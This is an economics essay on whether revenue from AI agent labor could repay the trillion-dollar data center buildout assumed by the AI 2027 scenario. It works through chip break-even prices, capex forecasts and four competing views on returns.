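# Would demand for AI agent labor pay for the compute buildout that scenarios assume?

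## What the scenarios assume and how a compute buildout earns back its cost

AI models run on specialized chips, which companies install in data centers by the hundred thousand. Worldwide spending on the chips, the buildings and their power supply is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Some forecasts of AI progress assume that this buildout will keep growing fast. One is AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. Companies in the scenario spend about a trillion dollars on AI data centers in 2027 and run very large numbers of AI agents in them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps,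 instead of answering one question. Investors can cover the cost for some years. After that the money has to come from customers who buy the agents' work, and forecasters and investors disagree about whether customers would pay enough.

### One chip

A single chip has to earn back its cost, just as a trillion dollars' worth of chips does. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis of the buildout, gives the example of a $50,000 chip that its owner writes off over five years, at $10,000 a year. The $50,000 is capital expenditure (capex), money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The chip's electricity is a running cost rather than capex, because the owner uses it up at once. Running costs are what the owner spends to keep a machine working after buying it, mainly on power and staff.

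The owner pays the $50,000 at the start and earns it back an hour of computing at a time. Five years hold 43,800 hours, so a buyer for every hour at $1.14 would return the purchase price. In practice some hours go unsold. Utilization is the share of available capacity in paid or productive use, and a chip that works 6,132 of the 8,760 hours in a year has a utilization of 70 percent. The break-even price, the price per hour of use at which the chip repays its purchase and running costs over its life, is then

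p = (K / (8,760 × L) + c) / u

where K is the purchase price, L the useful life in years (the years for which the chip earns enough to be worth running), c the running cost per hour and u the utilization. Suppose the running cost is 40 cents an hour, busy or idle. At 70 percent utilization the break-even price is $2.20. At 50 percent it is $3.08, and if the chip lasts only three years at 70 percent it is $3.29. These sums leave out the building, the interest on borrowed money and any profit.

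Once the owner has bought the chip, the $50,000 is spent whether or not the chip runs. It makes sense to keep selling hours at any price above the running cost, so in a glut the price can fall far below $2.20 before owners start switching machines off. Such a glut is called an overbuild, meaning capacity beyond what customers will buy at prices that cover its full cost. A chip that loses most of its value before it has repaid its cost is a stranded asset. If enough owners hold stranded chips, investment can go into a bust, a sharp and lasting fall with failures or write-downs among investors.

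Whether a price cut raises the seller's revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent price cut increases the quantity sold by roughly 20 percent, and revenue rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut increases the quantity sold by only about 5 percent, and revenue falls.

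### From the chip to the paying customer

Several companies usually stand between the chip and the person who pays for an agent's work. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, earns a gross margin of roughly 75 percent on them, according to Lee and Greenbaum. On a $50,000 sale, that leaves about $37,500 after the cost of making the chip. The buyer is typically a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns very large data centers and rents out or uses their capacity. The hyperscaler has to recover the cost of the chip, the building and the power from the rent it earns.

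The tenant may be a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Labs charge for subscriptions and for each unit of text that their models read or write. Some customers are software companies that build a lab's model into a product, such as one for accountants, and try to charge more for it than they pay the lab. The final buyer, such as an accounting firm that has an agent reconcile invoices, gains if the work is worth more to it than the price.

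Only that last payment, or fresh money from investors, comes from outside the chain. A lab's $50 billion of rent is a hyperscaler's revenue, and the hyperscaler may spend the same $50 billion on chips, but adding the two to get $100 billion in AI earnings would count the same money twice. High profits at Nvidia are also weak evidence of demand from the accounting firm. Chip makers are paid first, so they can profit for years from orders by buyers who turn out to have overestimated demand.

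Contracts determine who carries the risk in the meantime. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the buyer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. A lab that reserves $10 billion of computing a year and needs only half of it still owes $10 billion, so the hyperscaler is protected from the shortfall as long as the lab can pay.

The usual measure of whether a lab can pay for compute is run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A $30 billion run rate means monthly sales of about $2.5 billion. Anthropic had not collected $30 billion over the previous twelve months, and the figure is not a forecast for the next twelve.

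### What AI 2027 assumes

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to AI 2027, measures different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can be added together. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end chip of 2023 and 2024. For example, Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

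Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold, from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean's forecast for yearly spending on AI data centers is $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Compute grows much faster than spending because the forecast cost per H100e falls from $25,000 to $15,000 over the same years.

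These are supply figures. Dean multiplies the yearly improvement in chips (1.35 times) by the yearly growth in the number that factories can make (1.65 times), so total compute grows about 2.25 times a year. He considers physical limits, chiefly the supply of fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to that memory. He assumes that AI developers will start to earn tens of billions of dollars a year and that this revenue will sustain chip orders. Apart from a revenue projection for one leading company, he does not test whether customers would pay enough to cover a trillion dollars a year.

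Agent labor is easiest to count in agent-hours. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour at roughly human thinking speed, which Dean puts at about 10 words a second, or 36,000 words an hour. An agent that runs fifty times faster, as some do in the scenario, delivers fifty agent-hours in an hour.

The compute side of the forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running; Dean forecast 18 million. The evidence for 2026 is rougher. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year. Another 2.5-fold increase would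 mean sales of about 33 million in 2026 and a total above 50 million by December, ahead of Dean's 40 million. As a cross-check, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites hold about 12 million H100e, or about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute in July. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the count includes sites still under construction.

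### What companies are spending

Spending is also ahead of the scenario. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in nine months. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

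TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, tracks nine cloud providers: those four plus Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its October 14 forecast has them spending $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Such forecasts have become outdated quickly. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast a little over half as much for 2026, though it left out ByteDance. By May, the firm's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the figure to $830 billion.

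Lee and Greenbaum instead start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center sales, assume that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on AI computing, and work out what buildings and power plants the chips would need. On their assumptions, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips costs $80,500 with its share of the server, and needs roughly another $50,000 of building and a little under $10,000 of generating capacity. The result is $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totaling $7.6 trillion over the six years. They present this as a framework for testing assumptions rather than a forecast. The broadest total comes from Dell'Oro, another research firm, which expects more than $1 trillion of data center capex of every kind in 2026, as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports.

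| Source | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | AI data centers, worldwide | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | AI chips, buildings and power | | $765B | |
| Fitzgerald, October 2026 | All capex of four companies | | $720–740B | about $1T |
| TrendForce in EconoTimes, October 2026 | All capex of nine cloud providers | about $465B (implied) | $957B | over $1.5T |
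| Dell'Oro in IEEE ComSoc, June 2026 | All data centers, worldwide | | over $1T | |

The choice of companies explains only part of the spread, because five North American firms account for nearly 90 percent of TrendForce's total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). A larger problem is that company accounts do not separate AI from other spending. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and $51.1 billion of that, about 65 percent, went to its cloud business. The rest includes its retail warehouses, and even the cloud share pays for a lot of computing unrelated to AI. Lee and Greenbaum count AI alone, but they include power plants that a utility might build, which would not appear in Amazon's accounts.

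Leases also make it harder to judge spending from reported capex. Meta holds a 20 percent share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald does not know whether Meta's reported capex will include even that 20 percent. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these are more than five times its capex for the year.

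The amount of compute that a dollar of capex buys also varies. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90 percent in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, on about 36 percent more servers. Revenue grows faster than the number of servers partly because the machines are more powerful and partly because memory is scarce and expensive. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that memory will rise from 47 to 68 percent of the providers' capex between 2026 and 2027. That is hard to believe, because 68 percent of $1.5 trillion is about $1 trillion, more than TrendForce expects buyers to pay for all AI servers, including their memory. Memory's share probably will rise, though, which makes the fall in cost per H100e that Dean assumes for 2027 less likely. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to come down again as manufacturers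 add capacity. The scenario's costs for 2026 look about right. Spreading $765 billion over 33 million new H100e gives $23,000 each, and dividing Dean's own spending by his own production gives $24,000.

The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from their business after capex, fell to $62 billion over the last twelve months from $209 billion a year before. They will have to fund further growth in spending through higher revenue or borrowing.

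### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The users of this compute are a different set of companies. In December 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's xAI 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's median estimates, and some are quite uncertain, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. They total 6.1 million, under 40 percent of the roughly 16 million then in operation. Much of the remainder ranks advertisements and posts, runs smaller developers'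 models, or does other work for cloud customers.

Agents do not have to repay the whole buildout today. A chip that selects ads for Instagram earns back its cost through advertising revenue, whether or not anyone hires an agent. Recovering the cost is harder for AI labs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so each chip serving users had to earn enough to cover a research chip as well as itself.

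Both conditions are harder to meet in AI 2027. By the end of 2027, the two or three largest AI developers each use 15–20 percent of the world's compute, so advertising and ordinary cloud customers carry less of the cost. The leading company devotes only 13 percent of its compute to outside customers in the last quarter of that year, down from 30 percent in 2025, because it wants the rest for its own research. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI has recently quadrupled its compute every year, partly by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Once the top labs use most of those chips, quadrupling would require capex to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

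## Four answers to whether agent labor will pay for the buildout

People have given roughly four answers to whether agent labor will pay for growth at that pace. Some expect customers to pay, because agents will do work that now earns wages. Some expect revenue to fall far short of the cost. Others think AI will succeed but the investors who financed its data centers will lose money. And some think labs and governments would keep building even if customers never covered the cost. Several of the people below partly agree with more than one answer.

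### Demand will pay

The optimistic case starts from the fact that the labor market is much larger than the software market. Companies were spending about $250 billion a year on subscription software when Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* appeared, early in the AI boom. Wages worldwide total about $55 trillion a year, according to a reader who replied to David Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025). If AI saved 1 percent of those wages and added 3 percent to world output, percentages the reader calls arbitrary, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. Sellers of agents would need only about a quarter of that gain to take in a trillion dollars a year.

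In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100e, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, given what engineers now earn. (He is not related to Dylan Patel, a chip analyst cited later.) That rent is about $28.50 an hour, or 15 times the spot price of $1.90, which is the price of computing rented without a long contract. At the $25,000 per H100e that Dean assumes for 2025, the owner would recover the price of the hardware in about five weeks.

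The argument depends on a capable model that can run on one H100e and on employers valuing its output at an engineer's salary. Chips also have to stay scarce, so that employers bid against each other for them. If chips were plentiful, their rent would settle near the cost of supplying one more, however valuable the work.

Patel responds to the objection that ten million extra engineers might each be worth less than an engineer is today. He says it assumes that an economy has a fixed amount of work, a mistake people also make about immigration. Economists generally find that skilled immigrants do not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specializes and invents more. Patel admits that this may not hold for a labor supply that grows so much and so fast.

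He is more confident about scarcity. By his figures, the capacity available for AI roughly triples each year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 and new factories a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from switching production lines from other devices to AI chips, and that source will soon run out. Patel expects AI's share of one of the most advanced production processes to go from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027. Without the switching, capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

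Patel also reaches his conclusion from the labs' revenue, which is roughly

R = C × s × p / (1 − g)

where C is a lab's compute, s the share of it that serves customers, p the cost of a unit of compute and g the gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and lab compute threefold, so the other terms together have to rise about 3.3-fold to keep up the trend. Labs would rather not raise s, because they want the compute for training. If the margin did all the work, it would have to go from about 80 percent to 94 percent within a year, which Patel finds hard to believe. That leaves a higher price for compute. He does not insist that the trend will continue. Another tenfold year would take Anthropic to about $1 trillion of revenue.

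Expensive compute would also protect the best labs from cheaper rivals. Suppose a task uses $1 of compute, and the best lab charges another $2 for its model while a rival charges another $1. The totals are $3 and $2, so the better model costs 50 percent more. If the compute costs $20, the totals are $22 and $21, and the better model costs only about 5 percent more. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. A weaker model that needed more compute for the same task would lose even more of its price advantage.

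The market in 2026 gives this some support. Patel reports that spot prices had risen by more than 40 percent since February, and that Google was paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, about twice the spot rate. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* cites Microsoft's admission that its cloud business Azure would have grown faster if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters. According to Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026), cloud providers describe demand as "significantly ahead of supply," though they have an interest in saying so. The same report, published in January, found high-end chips easy to rent at a little over $2 an hour, so the later rise in price is better evidence of a shortage than the providers' statements.

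If the shortage ends, owners may be left with spare computing. McKinsey's *Investing in data centers today for ROI tomorrow* (2025) calls overbuilding "not much of a risk at all." McKinsey expects new models and new uses to absorb the spare computing, just as unanticipated new businesses used the extra bandwidth when broadband and mobile networks expanded and costs fell. For owners to recover their costs this way, the price elasticity of demand would have to be well above 1, so that cheaper computing raised total spending on it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* makes a similar claim, but with a condition. If further progress leads to agents that can automate most remote work, labs that learn to do more with each chip will buy more chips. Without new opportunities of that kind, the same efficiency would let them spend less.

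Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, joined the optimists in March 2026. He had argued for some time that a bubble could be a good thing, but in *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) he decided that there was no bubble. He added that his change of mind might be the best evidence of one.

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, is nearly as bullish about demand but expects lower prices. In *Dylan Patel – Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says a megawatt of compute, measured by the power a data center draws, costs a lab $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A lab with that margin can outbid almost anyone. Yet he thinks most compute will still sell for under $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027, because most builders need a signed customer before they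 can borrow, so the customer negotiates the price before the data center is built. Only companies that build with their own money, such as SpaceX and Meta, can wait and then ask for $25 million or more.

### Revenue will fall short

Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimates how much end customers would have to spend, over the life of the equipment, to justify one year of the buildout. His estimate was $200 billion in September 2023. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion as of July 2026, six times the $250 billion or so that he once gave as the size of the whole cloud market.

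He has also conceded a good deal. In December, Cahn (2025) wrote in *AI in 2026* that end revenue from AI was tens of billions of dollars a year and that big companies were struggling to use AI in-house. Seven months later, he reported a rumor that Anthropic alone had a revenue run rate of $60 billion. He wrote that "we should all stand in awe of that performance" and now sees a clearer path to earning back the spending, through AI that writes code.

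The growth rates favor the optimists more than the totals do. Anthropic's run rate was a little over $5 billion when Cahn wrote about it in 2025, so it rose roughly twelvefold in about a year. His estimate of the revenue required less than doubled. If both kept growing at those rates, the gap would close soon, so the pessimistic case depends on AI revenue growth slowing.

In an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky suggests that the boom in revenue from coding agents may be a "sugar high," with much slower growth once adoption among software engineers has peaked. Programmers adopted agents early and can often test an agent's work by running it. Accounting firms and hospitals may adopt them more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describe "many speed limits" between a new capability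 and its economic effect: someone has to build a product around it, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve it. Agents can therefore improve much faster than they take over people's tasks.

Delay is expensive for chip owners because chips, unlike land, have short useful lives. The owner of a chip bought in 2026 with a useful life of five years has to find customers for it by 2031. If accountants and hospitals don't adopt agents until 2036, their money will pay for chips bought later.

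Critics also doubt that sellers could keep prices high. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, expects AI companies to resemble airlines, with thin margins, heavy costs and a dependence on equipment that other companies make. He argues that they compete on price because they are all building more or less the same product. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument along with signs that American companies are turning to cheaper Chinese models. Cahn made the same comparison in 2024, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A railroad that owns the track between San Francisco and Los Angeles has something close to a monopoly, whereas data center owners sell computing by the hour and new competitors keep arriving. In a glut, these owners would undercut each other until the price neared the running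 cost.

Labs face a similar limit from open models, which anyone can download and run. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* puts these models a few months to a year behind the best ones. If the leading labs became very profitable, a newcomer could buy some chips, run an open model and undercut them. Dylan Patel, however, thinks that chips will keep their price, because anyone can rent a rack of them, install an open model and earn more than the rent. Both can be right, since competition among models can take away the labs' margin while hardware owners still have plenty of customers.

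For now, though, the labs' margins appear higher than an airline's. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic began to make a profit in the second quarter of 2026, and Dwarkesh Patel says the company's margin on its best public model is probably over 80 percent. Both claims come from outsiders, but they are hard to reconcile with Marcus's June claim that margins are low or negative.

Ed Zitron, who writes a combative newsletter about the AI industry, argues in *The AI Demand Bubble* that most of the apparent demand for AI comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He cites a Barclays estimate that they account for 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, and a Wells Fargo estimate that they account for 70 percent or more of Microsoft's. Without them, by Barclays' figures, Amazon would have $8.5 billion of AI revenue in a year when it plans $220 billion of capex. The hyperscalers have also put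 $77 billion into the two labs, by Zitron's count, some of which the labs pay back to rent computing capacity. He concludes that there is not much real demand for AI.

That goes too far. When a lab rents chips to serve an accounting firm that pays for the service, the demand is real, even though the hyperscaler's books show only the lab. A lab with a $60 billion run rate does not depend on investors' money alone. The estimates are also rough, as Zitron acknowledges. A UBS analyst puts the labs' share of Amazon's AI revenue at 59 percent. But his figures show how concentrated the risk is. If either lab stopped growing, the hyperscalers would have trouble finding another customer of that size.

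### The technology succeeds and its investors lose

People who expect this outcome accept much of the optimists' case about agents and much of the critics' case about prices. They expect agents to be very useful and the gains to go to whoever uses them. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, treats whether AI works and whether today's investments pay off as separate questions, and calls the buildout a productive bubble. It predicts that the infrastructure will outlast the firms paying for it.

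The best-known theory of this kind comes from the economist Carlota Perez. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, from mechanized cotton mills to computers. Each spread in two periods over about half a century.

Perez calls the first twenty or thirty years the installation period. Financiers back the new industries and compete to build their infrastructure. Early successes attract more money, and expected profits stop reflecting what customers are paying. The period ends in a frenzy and then a crash. After some years of recession and new rules, the deployment period begins. Companies that make and use things take over directing investment from people looking for quick financial gains. The technology spreads to ordinary businesses, and most of the public benefit arrives. Derek Thompson, in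 *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, summarizes the theory as overbuilding, "a crash and then a golden age."

The losses help bring about the golden age by making the infrastructure cheap. Suppose the owner of a nearly new $50,000 chip goes bankrupt and the chip sells for $10,000. With the same running cost, life and utilization, the new owner breaks even at about 90 cents an hour instead of $2.20. An application that could never have paid $2.20 is now a viable business, in effect subsidized by the first owner's investors. Cahn similarly argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that when infrastructure companies carry the risk, they subsidize the startups that build on them.

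Investors can also lose money without a crash if customers keep most of the value. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objects that it confuses value with price. A chip that does an engineer's work may produce $250,000 of output, but competition among the companies offering such chips should push the rent down toward the cost of the next-best alternative. The same reader points to Bitcoin mining, where extra machines do not increase miners' total earnings, and new miners join until the revenue per machine barely covers electricity, depreciation and the cost of capital. The comparison is limited because total AI revenue is not fixed, and the reader grants that shortages of factory equipment or power could keep rents high for years. Dylan Patel, though optimistic, also believes that users have captured most of the value so far. He thinks the trading firm Jane Street, for example, earns far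 more from the models than Anthropic earns in profit from Jane Street.

The usual reply to Perez's comparison is that chips do not last. Kedrosky wrote in July 2025 that "these are not railroads" and described AI data centers as short-lived facilities that need frequent new hardware to protect their margins (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the crash came in 2028 and ordinary businesses were not ready for agents until 2035, most of the chips from the boom would be too old to be worth running.

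This reply is strong on chips but weaker on the buildings and power supply that support them. Dylan Patel says data center buildings last 15 to 20 years and power plants last 30. In Lee and Greenbaum's cost figures, a chip and its share of the server make up about 57 percent of the total, and the building and power supply make up the rest. A bust would therefore leave behind a good deal of long-lived infrastructure, though its next owner would have to fill it with new chips.

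Perez's scheme also may not fit AI, because it describes new revolutions. If AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, which had its frenzy and crash around 2000, the scheme gives no particular reason to expect another crash and golden age.

### Revenue is the wrong test

Cahn challenges the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that companies build data centers to rent them out or sell what runs on them. In Cahn's thought experiment, a company knows AI will matter as much as the internet did and has no competitors. It would build slowly, watch how its cooling systems performed and wait for some revenue. The actual companies are in a hurry because they have rivals. When Microsoft builds more, Amazon has a reason to build more, and vice versa.

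Takshashila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A large firm risks more by falling behind, which could put it out of business, than by overinvesting, which would only lose it money. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion by overbuilding and $1 trillion by losing its place in AI. Building is then the better bet if it lowers the chance of losing that place by more than ten percentage points, even if the new data centers never earn anything. Every rival can make the same calculation, so they all build and may end up in the same relative position with much less cash.

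The labs have a more ambitious reason to build, which is that they hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Cahn wrote in 2025 that only AGI would justify the buildouts then under discussion, and that no other goal could explain the strategy of the companies borrowing most heavily. He thought this a poor bet because spending was accelerating while prominent researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI. By July 2026 he attributed the latest jump in capital spending to agents that can work on long tasks, so some of the progress he had found lacking in 2025 had arrived.

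Dylan Patel expects the labs to move compute away from customers as serving them becomes more profitable. He estimates that labs now use about 40 percent of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. If revenue per megawatt doubled, a lab could cut the customer share to 20 percent and earn the same revenue. It could instead keep the share at 40 percent and pay out the profit, but he thinks executives and boards would rather "go build AGI," as the leading company in AI 2027 does.

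On this account, sales are a way to raise money for research. Dwarkesh Patel says it is something of an industry joke that labs sell AI mainly to convince investors to fund larger models. A state might not need even that much revenue. Dylan Patel says China subsidizes its semiconductor industry more than all other countries combined, and he expects its government to speed up AI.

The argument is most vulnerable on the question of who will provide the cash. Dylan Patel expects the labs to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, against about $2 trillion of capex across the industry. Hyperscalers and lenders would have to cover the difference, and most of them want a return. Dwarkesh Patel raises the problem of shareholders. If a lab with 20 gigawatts moved a tenth of it from serving customers to training, and each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200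 billion a year. Shareholders might accept that if they believed AGI was close. If they refused, governments could step in, but Ma recalls that when OpenAI floated a federal backstop for data center financing, the outcry made it retreat.

### Where the answers part

The people above disagree on five points, and evidence bears on each of them separately.

- How much revenue does the buildout need? Cahn doubles the cost of the data centers to allow for profits along the chain. Thinner margins would lower the requirement, and so would a larger share of chips that pay for themselves through advertising.
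- What will customers pay for an agent's work? Dwarkesh Patel's price for a chip holds only if work stays nearly as valuable when millions of agents can do it. Kedrosky's "sugar high" requires other occupations to be slower or less willing buyers than software engineers have been.
- What happens to prices when capacity is plentiful? McKinsey expects new uses to absorb it, as they did with broadband. Marcus expects something closer to airlines. On Perez's theory both happen, with the fall in prices first and the new uses some years later, under different owners.
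- How long do the assets keep earning? With a useful life of eight years, slow adoption would be a nuisance for the owner of a chip. With three, it could be ruinous.
- Would spending continue without returns? If labs, hyperscalers or governments are willing to pay for a chance at AGI, weak sales could go on for years before building slowed. If lenders and shareholders set the pace, a few disappointing quarters might be enough.

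## How much revenue the agents would have to earn

Most estimates of the revenue required start from what the data centers cost. Cahn takes Nvidia's projected data center sales for the fourth quarter, scales them up to a year, and doubles them to include everything in a data center besides the chips. He then doubles the result again because he assumes that the hyperscaler and the AI company together keep half of what the final customer pays. His estimate of $1.5 trillion in required revenue for 2026 implies Nvidia sales of about $375 billion a year. He gets the same answer by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026.

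The second doubling is a special case of

R = K / (1 − m)

where R is the revenue required over the life of the equipment, K the capex and m the share of customers' money that goes to anything other than repaying it. If competition pushed m down from 50 to 25 percent, $750 billion of capex would need only $1 trillion of revenue. At 75 percent it would need $3 trillion. Cahn calls his method napkin math. He expects the version based on Nvidia's sales to come out increasingly low, because it undercounts other companies' chips and the rising cost of memory.

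Over a five-year life, $1.5 trillion comes to $300 billion a year, which is about the same as Goldman Sachs's break-even figure from September 2026. The match is partly coincidence, because Cahn's total, unlike a break-even figure, leaves room for profit.

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) puts the required revenue much higher, at $2 trillion a year for $500 billion of yearly capex. The consulting firm compares each year's capex with revenue in the same year, using the ratios that cloud providers have sustained. A quarter of the revenue goes to capex, and the rest goes to staff, electricity, research and profit.

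To compare the two methods, suppose companies spend $750 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years. They eventually have five years' purchases in service, and each year's purchases have to earn a fifth of their lifetime revenue annually. Total yearly revenue then has to equal the revenue that one year's purchases must earn over their lifetime.

| Method | Revenue per dollar of capex | To repay 2026's $750B alone, per year | If capex stays at $750B, per year |
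|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the capex and nothing else | $1 | $150B | $750B |
| Cahn | $2 | $300B | $1.5T |
| Bain | $4 | $600B | $3T |

The margin therefore makes the methods differ by a factor of two. The rest of the apparent gap between $300 billion and $3 trillion comes from whether one counts a single year's purchases or a buildout that continues indefinitely.

Bain also estimates how much of the $2 trillion customers could supply. If companies moved all their in-house computing to the cloud, used AI to save about 20 percent of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and R&D, and put all the savings into data centers, the total would still be $800 billion short. Salaries make up much of those budgets, so agents that could do half of the work would raise the 20 percent and narrow the gap considerably.

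### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how much more productive the AI business must have become for the investment to make sense. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $226 billion on capex in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027 bring the four-year total to $2,452 billion.

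Before the boom these companies spent about $155 billion a year. The Wachters assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion of replacements implies a stock worth $620 billion. In their model the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity multiplies by x, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it from 620 to 620x, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

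2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x)

The investments would lose money unless productivity rose by a factor of at least 2.7 or so. The AI sector's output would have to rise from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027, an increase of nearly $1.5 trillion. Under Cahn's rule, applied to the same four years of capex over a five-year life, the required revenue would be about $980 billion.

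The Wachters also require a 15 percent yearly return on AI equipment. Together with the 25 percent that wears out, this means each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents in its first year. Cahn's rule of $2 over five years comes to 40 cents a year too. But his 40 cents also has to cover electricity, staff and research, so his requirement looks rather low for investors who want 15 percent.

The result shows what managers would have to believe, but it doesn't show that customers will pay. The Wachters acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company could be building for a market share that they cannot all win. The required productivity gain, calculated separately for each company, ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. These figures also count all capital spending as AI investment, including Amazon's spending on warehouses.

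### Whether AI 2027 balances

AI 2027 assumes data center spending of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, a total of $2 trillion. Under Cahn's rule, that spending requires $4 trillion of revenue, or $800 billion a year over five years. Spreading the revenue over four years, roughly how long Dean assumes chips stay usable, would raise the figure to $1 trillion a year.

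The required revenue builds up gradually. If equipment starts to earn in the year of purchase and lasts five years, the industry needs to earn $160 billion in 2025, $400 billion in 2026 and $800 billion in 2027. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion a year, it would need $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $2 trillion in 2031.

A company that uses 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute would have to earn the same share of the $800 billion, or $120–160 billion a year. Dean puts the leading company's revenue at $140 billion in 2027.

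| Leading company in AI 2027 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Compute cost | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |

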